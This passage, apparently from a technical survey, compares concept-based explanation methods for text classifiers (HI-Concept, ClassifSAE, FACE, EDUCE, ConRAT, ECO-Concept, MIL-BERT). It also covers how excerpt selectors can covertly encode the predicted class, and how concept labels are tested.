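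HI-Concept, which Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) describe in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, is based on ConceptSHAP, but its training target is the classifier's own predictions, mistakes included. It also adds two terms. One requires the reconstruction to stay close to the original activation. The other, which Zhao and colleagues call the causality loss, rewards concepts whose removal changes the output:

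causality loss = −Σ |*g*(*d*(scores without concept *i*)) − *g*(*d*(all scores))|.

Here *g* is the head, *d* is the trained network that turns scores back into activations, and the sum covers the texts and the concepts removed. The term is meant to exclude concepts that are only correlated with the prediction.

Zhao and colleagues removed one loss term at a time when finding concepts for a BERT classifier of AG News articles. The concepts reproduced 99.92% of the classifier's decisions without the causality loss and 99.90% with it. Removing a concept changed this figure by an average of 2.95 percentage points without the causality loss and 10.54 with it, an increase the loss was designed to produce.

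It is less clear that the second set of concepts is more faithful to the classifier. The change is measured using activations that *d* produces, and *d* is trained to make that change large. The network *d* could learn to produce a very different activation whenever a score is missing, even if the classifier makes little use of that concept in its original activations. The large effect is therefore partly a product of the training, so a check that does not rely on *d* is needed.

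**ClassifSAE**, proposed by Le Bail and colleagues, starts from a top-*k* autoencoder. It sets aside a small group of features, 20 in the main experiments, and trains a linear classifier to reproduce the original classifier's predicted labels from those features alone. This encourages the autoencoder to put class information in that group and use the other features for the rest of the reconstruction. The analyst keeps only the small group as concepts.

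Another term limits how often each feature can activate. In a batch of 500 texts with a limit of 10%, a feature can be active on 50 texts without penalty, and training penalises any activation beyond that. On average across datasets, concepts from an ordinary autoencoder were active on 18% to 45% of texts, depending on the language model, compared with 8% to 10% for ClassifSAE. The limit discourages vague features that activate on nearly every text, but it also discourages features for concepts that are common. If half of all reviews contain complaints about pace, the penalty favours dividing these complaints among several features.

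ClassifSAE doesn't run the original head during training, which makes it fast. For the largest language model tested (8 billion parameters), it took 14 minutes on AG News, whereas HI-Concept took 84. The drawback is that the added linear classifier determines which features matter, and it may compute the same labels differently from the original head.

The most direct extension of NMF comes from work on image classifiers. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty to the objective:

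minimise ½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖² + λ · KL(*g*(*A*) ‖ *g*(*UW*ᵀ)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The user sets λ to control how much the predictions count relative to the activations.

Bhusal and colleagues show that a small reconstruction error does not guarantee that the network will make the same prediction. They took images that a network classified correctly, rebuilt the activations from concepts, and ran the head again. With CRAFT, the image method on which COCKATIEL is based, the network still classified only 40% of the train images correctly. With FACE, it classified all of them correctly. FACE also reduced the average divergence between the class probabilities before and after reconstruction, but the size of the reduction varied a great deal. The divergence fell only from 0.240 to 0.220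 for one network on the ImageNet photo collection, but from 0.160 to 0.022 for another on photos of faces.

The formula would work for text wherever the activations are non-negative, as they are after COCKATIEL's ReLU. But Bhusal and colleagues tested it only on convolutional image networks, and they warn that moving it to transformers, which include BERT, is not straightforward. They also found that λ needs tuning. Very large values made the explanations less faithful on two image collections with many classes, while a collection with four classes benefited from much larger values.

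### What the predictions change

Methods that use only activations suit an analyst who wants to know what the classifier represents. The concepts they find may describe topic, style or length, and some may have no effect on the decision. An analyst who wants to explain decisions has to test afterwards whether these concepts affect the head's output, as COCKATIEL does.

Using the predictions makes the concepts more likely to affect the head's output, but it can also make them trivial. In the example with one concept, the direction (1, 0, 0) works because it is the score for "negative" before the head subtracts 3. Explaining that a review is negative because it scores highly on negativity is accurate but useless. Any training objective that rewards influence on the output also rewards concepts that restate the class, because nothing influences the output more than the class itself.

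ClassifSAE can find distinctions within a class. From a language model trained to classify AG News articles, Le Bail and colleagues obtained separate concepts for technology companies and for cybersecurity and spam, which are more specific than the class "science and technology". These examples were selected, so they don't show how often ClassifSAE finds such distinctions. When the researchers tested ClassifSAE's two additions separately, the added classifier mainly increased the concepts' influence on the output, and the limit on activation mainly increased their coherence.

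### Choosing the layer

Concepts from late layers tend to match the classes more closely. Zhao and colleagues extracted ten concepts from each of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of a BERT classifier. In layer 12, most concepts corresponded to a single class and were more coherent. Concepts from earlier layers mixed classes and sometimes captured grammar, with groups containing only nouns or only adjectives.

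Removing a concept changed the output by about 0.150 on average in layers 3, 6 and 9, compared with 0.058 in layer 12. But the researchers used token activations in the earlier layers and the summary token in layer 12. Because the unit of analysis changed along with the layer, the difference doesn't show that earlier concepts matter more.

Le Bail and colleagues used only one activation per text and trained ClassifSAE separately at every layer of two language models. Concepts from earlier layers generally reproduced fewer of the classifier's decisions. In those layers, the chosen token's activation does not yet contain the information from the whole text. The concepts' coherence varied more from layer to layer, with some peaks in the middle layers, but was also generally better in later layers.

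A late layer is a reasonable default for explaining decisions with one activation per excerpt. If the concepts from that layer mostly repeat the class names, the analyst can extract concepts from a few layers earlier instead. Plain NMF can only be used on layers with no negative activations.

### Choosing the number of concepts

Reconstruction error alone can't determine how many concepts to use, because adding a concept never increases the lowest possible error. In the film-review example, NMF with three concepts could return (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The reconstruction would be perfect, but the analyst would learn nothing because the scores would just be the original activations.

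Most studies of text classifiers use between 10 and 20 concepts. Jourdan and colleagues tried both 10 and 20 on beer reviews. For each of four aspects of the beer, they looked for the concept that best matched the words people had marked. They scored the matches from 0 to 100, with lower scores for missing words or wrongly including them. The average score was 45.5 with 10 concepts and 47 with 20, so the extra ten made little difference overall, although the score for appearance rose from 59.7 to 69.4.

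Zhao and colleagues tested a wider range, from 3 to 100 concepts. Removing a concept usually had the largest effect when the number of concepts was close to the number of classes, probably because each concept could then stand for a whole class. Using more concepts reproduced more of the classifier's decisions and usually made the concepts more coherent, but very large numbers added noise to the training. On image classifiers, Bhusal and colleagues found large gains in faithfulness up to about 25 concepts and small gains after that.

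The analyst can start with about ten concepts and add more until the share of reproduced decisions stops improving. The analyst should then read each concept's top excerpts. Two concepts with nearly the same excerpts suggest that the number is too high, and a concept whose excerpts fall into unrelated groups suggests that it is too low. Refitting with COCKATIEL takes only a few minutes on a graphics processor, so it is easy to try several numbers.

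### Stability across runs

Many of these methods start from random numbers, so a second run on the same data can give different concepts. In the film-review example, k-means with three groups has four equally good solutions, each with a total squared distance within groups of 8.5. Two of them keep e3, e4 and e6 together and separate either e2 or e5 from the other complaints. The other two keep e1, e2 and e5 together and separate either e4 or e6. The starting point determines which solution the analyst sees.

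Fel and colleagues measured a related kind of stability on image networks by extracting concepts from different subsets of the data, matching the closest concepts across subsets, and comparing their directions. On their scale, where lower is more stable, k-means scored between 0.04 and 0.08, NMF between 0.14 and 0.17, and PCA between 0.38 and 0.43. K-means was the most stable method but had the largest reconstruction error. The experiment varied the data and not the random start, so it does not measure how much a text classifier's concepts would change if someone reran the same method on the same data.

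Comparisons of methods often leave out how much the concepts vary between runs. Le Bail and colleagues used the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, for all their training runs, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Bhusal and colleagues repeated their experiments five times and reported the spread of the evaluation scores. This is more informative, but two runs can get the same score with different concepts. FACE also starts from a factorisation based on SVD instead of random numbers. A fixed start like this can make runs agree without making the result any better than the alternatives.

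Interpreto includes a stability measure, but a researcher can also check stability by hand. This involves running the method five times with different seeds, matching concepts between runs by the similarity of their directions, and comparing the top excerpts of each matched pair. The researcher then repeats the process with different halves of the data. If "complaints about pace" appears in every run and "tedious scripts with famous casts" appears in only one, the explanation should not rely on the second concept.

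## Classifiers that select their own excerpts

Built-in methods train a new classifier to pick out excerpts, turn them into concepts and predict from those concepts. The excerpts are then part of the computation, but this is only a limited guarantee of faithfulness, because the part of the network that picks the excerpts has usually processed the whole text first.

### EDUCE

Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, describe a classifier that reduces each text to a list of yes-or-no answers, one per concept. The user chooses the number of concepts (ten in the main experiments) but does not say what they should be. For each concept, the classifier goes through these steps:

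1. A recurrent network, which processes words in order, runs over the whole text in both directions and scores every word as a possible start of the excerpt. The classifier samples a start word, favouring high scores.
2. It samples an end word in the same way, from the positions that make the excerpt three to ten words long.
3. It averages the vectors of the words in the excerpt. These vectors are fixed, so a word has the same one in every text. From the average it computes the probability that the concept is present, and it samples a yes or a no.

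A linear layer then predicts the class from the yes-or-no answers alone. Each "yes" adds a fixed weight to each class's score, so a reader can see how much each concept contributes.

The classifier selects an excerpt from every text for every concept, even when it marks the concept as absent. In the paper's illustration, it selects "Retails sales bounced back", "the government said" and "a midsummer slump" from a business story for three different concepts. It marks the first two concepts as present and the third as absent.

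Nothing in these steps gives a concept a consistent meaning. Bouchacourt and Denoyer therefore train a second classifier at the same time, which receives an excerpt and has to tell which concept it belongs to. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × sorting error,

where λ sets how much the sorting counts. Only excerpts with a "yes" enter the sorting error.

On AG News, EDUCE classified 87.5% of articles correctly, compared with 92.1% for a plain recurrent network that used the full text. Without the second classifier it reached 88.2%, so most of the loss comes from reducing the text to ten yes-or-no answers. To measure the second classifier's benefit, the researchers trained a new classifier on some of the excerpts from the test articles and tested it on the rest. It assigned 78% to the right concept, compared with 31% when EDUCE had trained without the sorting error. On DBpedia, which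 has encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes, these figures were 82% and 26%, and EDUCE's accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 98.8% for the plain network.

Sorting accuracy shows that the concepts' excerpts are easy to tell apart, but not that each concept has one meaning. One AG News concept included "launch of a video display chip", "his ever-growing swimming" and "illegality of downloading". Bouchacourt and Denoyer concede that this concept is less clearly defined than the others.

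### ConRAT

Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, present ConRAT, a classifier for reviews that also selects one excerpt per concept. All its excerpts have the same length, such as 10 or 20 words for beer reviews, so the selector only has to choose where each one starts. A switch then turns off the concepts that the review does not discuss. A further network processes the words of each remaining excerpt and gives it a score for each class, and the classifier adds these up:

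score for a class = Σ *α*ₖ *s*ₖ *P*ₖ.

Here *P*ₖ is the score of excerpt *k* for that class, *s*ₖ is 1 if the concept is switched on and 0 if it is off, and *α*ₖ is a learned weight for the concept. Suppose "the plot drags on forever" scores 3 for "negative" with a weight of 1, "a famous cast" scores −1 with a weight of 0.5, and the third concept is off. The total is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the reader can see how much each excerpt contributed. Because the score depends on the words of the excerpt, one concept can count for a class in one review and against it in another, whereas in EDUCE a concept that is present always counts the same way.

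Two penalties keep the concepts distinct during training. One grows when two concepts select the same words, and the other grows when their internal representations are similar. In an experiment with five concepts, removing the penalty for selecting the same words raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1%, but the excerpts were a worse match for the passages people had marked. Antognini and Faltings attribute the extra accuracy to accidental correlations between words and ratings.

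### ECO-Concept

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* that concepts learned without human labels are often hard to understand, and they use language models to steer training towards clearer ones. Their classifier, ECO-Concept, starts from RoBERTa's token activations. Twenty concepts compete for each token, so most of a token's attention goes to only a few of them. The classifier sums each concept's attention over all the tokens, and a linear layer predicts the class from the twenty sums. Penalties encourage each concept to pick up similar content in different texts, and different concepts to pick up different content.

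Once this classifier works, GPT-4o receives ten texts in which a concept has strong attention, with the attention marked. It either summarises the concept or reports that the concept has no clear meaning. GPT-4o mini then uses the summary to predict which words the concept covers in other texts. Further training penalises differences between these predictions and the classifier's attention, with more weight on important concepts. If a concept has no clear meaning, training pushes its attention towards zero. The cycle repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

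On AG News, 70% of ECO-Concept's concepts had an identifiable meaning, compared with 65% for COCKATIEL and 35% for ConceptSHAP. Across seven datasets, ECO-Concept's figure ranged from 60% to 85%. This measure closely resembles what ECO-Concept was trained on, which gives it an advantage. However, people also found its concepts easier to tell apart in an intruder test.

Sun and colleagues also compare it with two earlier built-in methods. SelfExplain treats phrases from a text's parse tree as concepts. ProtoTEx classifies a text by its distance from learned prototypes, which people interpret by looking at representative training texts.

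### MIL-BERT and very long texts

Some texts are too long for a BERT-type encoder to process at once. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) cuts them into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, and runs each through RoBERTa separately. In the main version, a linear layer gives every excerpt a score for every class. The text's score for a class is the highest score that any of its excerpts gets for that class.

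Suppose a long review has three excerpts, which score 0.2, 2.1 and −1.0 for "negative" and 0.5, −0.3 and 1.4 for "not negative". The review scores 2.1 for "negative", from the second excerpt, and 1.4 for "not negative", from the third. The classifier therefore labels the review negative, and the explanation consists of those two excerpts.

Training normally has to keep the intermediate results for every excerpt in memory. MIL-BERT first scores every excerpt without keeping these results, then runs only the highest-scoring excerpts again to learn from them. Memory use depends on the number of selected excerpts, though computing time still grows with the length of the text. Cadigan and colleagues used MIL-BERT on collections of celebrities' tweets, the longest of which had more than 880,000 tokens.

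It set a new best result for predicting a celebrity's gender and occupation from these tweets, but did worse than an earlier system on year of birth and fame. Cadigan and colleagues suspect that the clues to age and fame are not concentrated in single excerpts. MIL-BERT was the best method on only one of the four long-document datasets in a benchmark.

Each excerpt MIL-BERT selects is a window of 256 tokens, the length of a long paragraph, so the researchers apply an attribution method to find the important words inside it. MIL-BERT also selects excerpts by class without grouping them into concepts. An analyst who wants concepts would have to collect the selected excerpts from many texts and group them.

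### Is the selection faithful by definition?

Antognini and Faltings write that ConRAT's selection is "by definition faithful to the model's inner workings". The claim has some basis, because the predictor, which turns excerpts into a class, receives only the selected words. But the other words can affect which excerpts the selector picks, and that choice can convey the class to the predictor.

Suppose a selector may pass on only one word, and take 100 film reviews, half of them negative, that all contain both "the" and "a". The selector works out the class from the whole review. It then passes on "the" if the review is negative and "a" if it is not:

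| Review | Class according to the selector | Word passed on | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The plot drags on forever and a famous cast cannot save it." | negative | "the" | negative |
| "A tense thriller with the best chase of the year." | not negative | "a" | not negative |
| "The critics hated it, but I had a wonderful time." | not negative | "a" | not negative |

If the selector is right about 46 of the 50 negative reviews and 46 of the 50 others, the whole classifier is 92% accurate. The predictor receives only "the" or "a", and swapping one for the other reverses its prediction. But a reader can't learn from the word "the" why the first review is negative, because the classifier made its decision in the selector and the explanation covers only what happened afterwards.

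EDUCE's sorting error would not prevent this. Excerpts with "the" and excerpts with "a" are easy to tell apart, so a selector using this code could get a very good sorting score. Longer excerpts would not prevent it either, because a 40-word news story contains 276 different stretches of three to ten words to choose from. ConRAT's equations keep each excerpt in its original position and blank out the rest of the document, so the excerpt's position alone could indicate the class.

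A reader would notice that "the" is an odd explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invent a case that is harder to spot. A review reads: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews, so it chooses "negative". But it selects "disappointed" as the excerpt, because its training rewarded words that people had marked as good reasons. The explanation makes the error look like an innocent misreading. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction, although "Iran" does not appear in the explanation.

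### Evidence from trained models

Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for such signals in three existing rationale models for text. They recorded which positions each model selected, then trained another network to predict the model's output from those positions, without the words. On AG News, accuracy was 35% to 42%, where chance is 25%. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy was 54% and 69% for two of the models, where chance is 50%.

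They then tried to guess the prediction from the number of commas, full stops, capital letters and similar features in the selected words. On AG News, these guesses were right 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 41% when the counts came from the full articles. Selecting the words had therefore made these counts more informative about the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this does not prove that the predictor uses such signals. Some of it has innocent explanations. For example, the words that identify a sports story may tend to come earlier than those that identify a business story. FRESH, one of the three models, trains its selector and predictor separately, but its positions were also informative, so separate training does not rule the problem out.

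In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector and predictor together to recognise handwritten digits, and let the selector pass only one pixel of each image to the predictor. The predictor was still 96.0% accurate, close to the 97.8% of a network that received the whole image. One pixel out of 784 cannot show which digit somebody wrote, but its position can serve as a code for the answer. A separate network that had not learned the code was only 11.4% accurate on the same pixels, about the same as guessing.

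They also prove that training rewards this. The best solution selects at most one position if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many input positions as classes, and training penalises every extra selected position. The proof does not require the input to be an image, and text easily meets the condition on positions, since even a short news story has far more words than AG News has classes. But the result describes a fully optimised model. EDUCE and ConRAT have other constraints, and actual training may stop well short of the optimum.

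A selector can also leave out words that determine how to interpret the rest. In the earlier example of sarcasm, a selector could recognise the mockery from the sentence about the hero's death, then pass on only an excerpt that the predictor treats as negative. Jethani and colleagues tested a numerical version of this problem on artificial data, in which one variable determined which of the others mattered. Methods that trained the selector and predictor together included that variable in only 24% to 62% of cases.

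### Remedies

Jethani and colleagues suggest using a predictor that cannot learn the selector's code. They train it on inputs with a random half of the features removed, so the choice of features carries no information about the class. They call this predictor EVAL-X when they use it to test finished explanations, and it produced the 11.4% above. In REAL-X, it replaces the ordinary predictor during training, so the selector has to find features that are informative in themselves. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and its selections scored 86.7% under EVAL-X. REAL-X selected the deciding variable in the artificial data every time.

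The test needs adapting for excerpts, because removing random words leaves scattered fragments, while EDUCE and ConRAT pass on a few short, unbroken stretches of text. It would make more sense to train the evaluator on randomly chosen stretches of the same number and length.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem in terms of conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the class if knowing that the selector chose certain words gives more information about the class than the words themselves do. In the example with 100 reviews, every review contains "the", so its presence leaves the chance of "negative" at 50%. But 92% of the reviews for which the selector chose "the" are negative, and this difference comes entirely from the choice. On one task, Puli and colleagues found that explanations generated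 by a large language model also encoded the answer.

For short, common excerpts, an analyst can make this comparison by counting. If a concept selects "the end of" mostly in negative reviews, say 90% of the time, but only half of all reviews containing that phrase are negative, then the selection gives information about the review's sentiment that the phrase alone does not. Longer excerpts rarely occur twice, so the comparison requires a trained evaluator.

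However, a selector can pass EVAL-X and still encode its prediction in the words it chooses. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a deliberate attempt to do this on film reviews, using words that are statistically typical of the predicted class. With explanations of ten tokens, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, and the test did not detect the encoding because a word such as "boring" does predict a negative review. EVAL-X can expose an arbitrary code such as "the" and "a", but it may miss a selector that decides on other grounds and then picks a suitable word, as in the example about Iran.

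Jacovi and Goldberg propose fixing this by reversing the order. The predictor first classifies the full text, the selector then looks for words that support this decision, and a final check confirms that the predictor chooses the same class from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the prediction, and selecting excerpts does not reduce accuracy. But the explanation now shows only that the selected words are enough to produce the same decision. They may not be the words that produced it on the full text.

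MIL-BERT avoids much of the problem by processing every excerpt separately, so an excerpt has the same scores whatever the rest of the document contains. It could not give "the" a high score for "negative" in one review and a low one in another. Cadigan and colleagues designed it this way to handle long texts, but the design also protects against hidden signals better than the other built-in methods here. Its drawback is that the classifier cannot use context from outside the window.

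ECO-Concept does not have this protection, since RoBERTa's activation for each token reflects the surrounding text. The feedback from the language models should discourage an arbitrary code, because nobody would expect a concept such as "complaints about pace" to cover the word "the". It would do less against a concept that responds to complaints about pace only when the rest of the review is also negative, because the marked words would still fit the summary. Sun and colleagues' main experiments measure accuracy and how well people understand the concepts, and neither measure would reveal this dependence on the rest of the review.

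### Leakage through concept scores

A similar problem affects concept bottleneck models, which score a text for a set of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as leakage, in which the prediction relies on unintended signals in the concept scores instead of the concepts themselves.

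For example, a model might score reviews that complain about pace at 0.7 if they are negative overall and at 0.6 if they are not. Both scores mean that the complaint is present, but the last layer can use the difference to recover the class. Rounding the scores to yes or no, as EDUCE does, removes this difference. The rounded answers could still encode the class, however, since ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations and AG News has only four classes.

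Bhan and colleagues report figures consistent with leakage. On DBpedia, an earlier bottleneck model called CB-LLM classified 99.3% of texts correctly, but its F1 score for detecting the concepts was only 56 (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 100 is perfect). A model that classifies this accurately despite often getting the concepts wrong is probably using other information in the concept scores. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to turn CB-LLM's numerical scores into yes-or-no answers for the comparison, and a language model supplied the reference answers.

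Their own method, CT-CBM, adds a second path during training that runs from the activation to the class without passing through the concepts. Information that no concept covers can take this path, so training is less likely to encode it in the concept scores. They keep adding concepts until the model performs at least 95% as well without the second path as with it, then remove the path. On DBpedia, CT-CBM reached an F1 of 92.9 on the concepts and 99.5% accuracy on the classes. Its concept scores therefore match the concepts' names much better, but the last layer may still use other information in the scores.

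### The cost in accuracy

Four studies that include AG News give an idea of the cost:

| Built-in method | Accuracy | Plain classifier in the same study | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDUCE | 87.5% | 92.1% | Bouchacourt and Denoyer |
| ProtoTEx | 91.5% | 94.1% | Sun and colleagues |
| SelfExplain | 92.5% | 94.1% | Sun and colleagues |
| CT-CBM | 90.6% | 91.0% | Bhan and colleagues |
| ECO-Concept | 94.1% | 94.1% | Sun and colleagues |
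| Rationale models | 33% to 199% more errors | – | Jacovi and Goldberg |

The plain classifiers differ between studies, so figures are comparable only within a row. Still, the more recent methods lose little or no accuracy on this dataset. ECO-Concept matched or slightly exceeded RoBERTa's accuracy on all seven datasets that Sun and colleagues tried.

AG News is an easy task, though, and performance can drop more on harder ones. On medical abstracts, CT-CBM classified 56.7% correctly, compared with 62.7% for BERT. On a collection of European laws with more than 4,000 possible labels, MIL-BERT scored 69.2 and BERT scored 73.1.

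A classifier can also be accurate for reasons that do not improve its explanation. ConRAT matched a network that used the full beer reviews, at about 91%, but it had been trained to imitate that network's output. In the experiment with five concepts, its accuracy was 86.5% without imitation and 89.6% with it. A selector that signals the class also gives excellent accuracy, as the single-pixel experiment shows. If a classifier loses no accuracy when limited to a few words, researchers should check why.

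### When to choose a built-in method

A built-in method cannot explain why an existing classifier made its decisions, because it produces a different classifier, which may reach the same decisions for other reasons. An auditor of a system already in use therefore needs a post hoc method.

Sun and colleagues argue for built-in methods because post hoc concepts played no part in training, so nothing guarantees that the model uses them. This is a reason to test post hoc concepts, and such tests exist. A built-in classifier guarantees a faithful explanation only of its last step, from the excerpts or concept scores to the class.

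A built-in method makes most sense for a new system whose users must be able to check or dispute the passages behind a decision, and for a task where a few short passages are normally enough to decide the answer. For example, it suits finding a threat in a long collection of messages, but not estimating an author's age from their general style. For long texts, a selector that scores each excerpt separately is safer.

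Before adopting a classifier that selects its own excerpts, a team should train a plain classifier with the same encoder on the same data and compare the two over several runs. It should then give the selected excerpts to an evaluator trained on random excerpts. If the evaluator does much worse than the selecting classifier's own predictor, the choice of excerpts is probably encoding the class. A selector can still pass this test if it infers the class from the full text and then picks excerpts that support it, so the team should also change words outside the excerpts, such as "Iran" to "Hawaii", and see whether the prediction changes.

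## Naming a concept from its excerpts and checking the name

The grouping methods return each concept as a list of numbers. An analyst interprets the concept by reading the excerpts with the highest scores, finding which of their words produce those scores, and writing a label. Most readers of an explanation rely on the labels and never go back to the excerpts, so a wrong label can mislead them even if the concept is sound.

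### Finding the words behind a score

A top excerpt often contains more than one idea. In the film-review example, e5 ("a tedious script despite its famous cast") is among the top three excerpts for the "dull" direction, but the list does not show which of its seven words put it there. COCKATIEL's last step, occlusion, deletes one word at a time and rescores the excerpt.

Let *h* be the encoder and *W*ₖ the direction of concept *k*. Jourdan and colleagues define the score of an excerpt *x* as

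*u*ₖ(*x*) = the number *u* ≥ 0 that minimises ½‖*h*(*x*) − *uW*ₖ‖².

The importance of word *j* for the concept is the drop in this score when the word is gone:

*φ*(*k*, *x*, *j*) = *u*ₖ(*x*) − *u*ₖ(*x* without *j*).

The minimum is easy to find by hand. Multiply the activation by the direction, divide by the direction multiplied by itself, and replace a negative result with zero. For e5 and "dull", this gives (4 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 2.2. For "cast and crew", it gives 1.4. Suppose that deleting three of the words changes the activation as follows:

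| Word deleted | Activation without it | Drop in "dull" | Drop in "cast and crew" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tedious" | (0, 1, 2) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| "famous" | (4, 2.5, 1) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "cast" | (4, 2, 0) | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Almost all of the "dull" score comes from "tedious". The same word also appears to contribute 0.4 to "cast and crew", which makes no sense to a reader. The cause is again that the two directions overlap and the formula fits them one at a time. Fitting them together, as NMF did, is safer when concepts overlap. Here it gives e5 scores of 2 and 1 and reduces the unwanted drops (0.4, 0.1 and 0.2) to zero.

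Jourdan and colleagues colour each word by the concept it matters most to, with a darker shade for a larger drop. They also delete whole clauses when single words are too fine a unit. They chose occlusion partly because an earlier comparison found it more faithful than several gradient-based methods, on both BERT and an older type of network.

Deleting one word at a time can miss important words when another word has the same effect. In "a slow, tedious script", either adjective alone might keep the score high, so both would look unimportant. The analyst should also delete them together.

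The drop is negative when deleting words raises the score. In the earlier review "Nobody could complain that the plot drags on forever", deleting the first four words raises the complaint score from 1 to 4, so their importance is −3. A display that colours only the words that raise a score would leave the negation unmarked.

### Writing the label

Jourdan and colleagues named their concepts by hand after looking at the important words. For film reviews that the classifier called negative, the three most important concepts were "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". The first mostly restates the class, while the third gives a reason for it. The researchers acknowledge that the labels depend on who writes them.

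Language models can write labels much faster. For ECO-Concept, Sun and colleagues limit GPT-4o's summaries to ten words and let it answer "No relation found" instead. That option is worth copying because a model that must supply a label can produce an uninformative one, like the earlier AG News label that fitted almost any article.

Across seven datasets, human raters' average agreement with GPT-4o's summaries ranged from 4.14 to 4.63 on a five-point scale. The raters judged each summary against three of the concept's strongest examples, so their agreement shows that the summaries describe those examples well, but not necessarily the concept's other texts.

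A label based on only a few examples can be too narrow. Li and colleagues describe a concept that responded to LaTeX typesetting code. GPT-4 saw only a handful of examples and described the concept as mathematical symbols and markup. When GPT-4 used this description to guess where the concept was active in other text, its guesses did not match the real activations.

### Testing the label on other excerpts

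A useful label lets someone who has not seen the scores predict which new excerpts will score high, so the analyst needs to keep some excerpts back when writing it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated version of this test. GPT-4o mini writes a description from up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most strongly. A second copy of the model then receives the description and 100 other texts, of which 50 activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 are random texts that do not, and picks out the ones that activate it. The score is the share of texts it classifies correctly, so guessing would give 50%.

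Someone who reads only the top excerpts might call a concept "furious complaints about pace", although it also responds to mild remarks such as "a little slow" in e6. Middling excerpts would show that "furious" is wrong, and might also reveal a second meaning absent from the top ones. If a label fits many excerpts with a score of zero, it is too broad.

ECO-Concept's own check uses a narrower range of texts. GPT-4o mini applies each label only to the texts in which its concept is strongest, up to 100 per concept. This can reveal that a label fits the wrong words in those texts, but not that it also fits thousands of texts in which the concept is absent.

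Random texts are also an easy test. Suppose a concept responds only to complaints about pace but is labeled "complaints about the film". All 50 of the activating excerpts fit this label. If 15 of the 50 random excerpts contain some other complaint, the language model gets those 15 wrong and the label scores 85%, which looks good. If the analyst replaces the random excerpts with 50 complaints about acting or sound, the label scores 50%, no better than guessing.

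Near misses like these do most to separate a precise label from a vague one. The analyst can look for them in the data or write a few. For the label "complaints that the film is dull", they might be:

| New excerpt | What the label predicts | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "two hours felt like five" | high score | the concept responds to certain words, such as "boring" |
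| "the slow-motion chase is superb" | low score | the concept responds to the word "slow" |
| "the acting is wooden" | low score | the concept covers complaints in general |
| "a quiet film that takes its time" | low score | the concept covers any mention of pace |

The first row checks whether the concept responds to everything its label covers. Le Bail and colleagues call this recall, and mostly leave it out of their evaluation because measuring it requires knowing which texts contain the idea. In practice, a few hand-written excerpts are enough to catch a label that is too broad, but not to measure recall.

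### Finding the intruder

Other tests ask whether a concept's excerpts belong together, whatever its label. In an intruder test, a person sees several excerpts from one concept and one from elsewhere, and has to pick out the one that does not belong. Sun and colleagues showed four highlighted texts per question, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They recruited 42 participants and compared ECO-Concept with three other methods:

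| Dataset | ECO-Concept | COCKATIEL | ConceptSHAP | ProtoTEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 77% | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Beer reviews | 75% | 63% | 48% | 50% |
| Hotel reviews | 77% | 67% | 48% | 48% |
| IMDB film reviews | 90% | 83% | 63% | 68% |
| AG News | 90% | 77% | 68% | 75% |
| Real and fake news on Twitter | 87% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| Citations in scientific papers | 70% | 68% | 43% | 35% |

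ECO-Concept came first on every dataset. Each percentage appears to rest on about 60 answers, since each method had 20 concepts and each question got three answers. If so, ECO-Concept led COCKATIEL by about eight answers on AG News, but by one answer on Twitter and one on citations.

The test does not penalise repetition. ConceptSHAP reached 85% on Twitter, although a language model judged only 30% of its concepts there distinct. If a method finds the same topic six times, people can still spot an intruder in each list. The test's difficulty depends on where the intruder comes from. A sentence about parking is easy to spot among complaints about pace, but a complaint about acting would be harder.

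Different measures of coherence can also disagree. On IMDB, GPT-4o could identify a meaning for only 35% of COCKATIEL's concepts, but people found the intruder 83% of the time. This may be because people can sense that a text is out of place without being able to say in ten words what the others share.

### Similarity between sentences

Le Bail and colleagues avoid human judges because other researchers cannot reproduce their ratings exactly, and language models as judges because the results depend on the wording of the prompt. Their alternative, ConceptSim, uses a separate network, Sentence-BERT, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They first split the test sentences into two groups, those that activate the concept and those that do not, by clustering their scores. ConceptSim is then the average cosine similarity between all pairs of activating sentences:

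ConceptSim(*j*) = average of cos(*e*(*s*), *e*(*s*′)) over all pairs *s*, *s*′ that activate concept *j*,

where *e*(*s*) is Sentence-BERT's list of numbers for sentence *s*. If three sentences activate a concept and their pairwise similarities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the concept scores 0.6.

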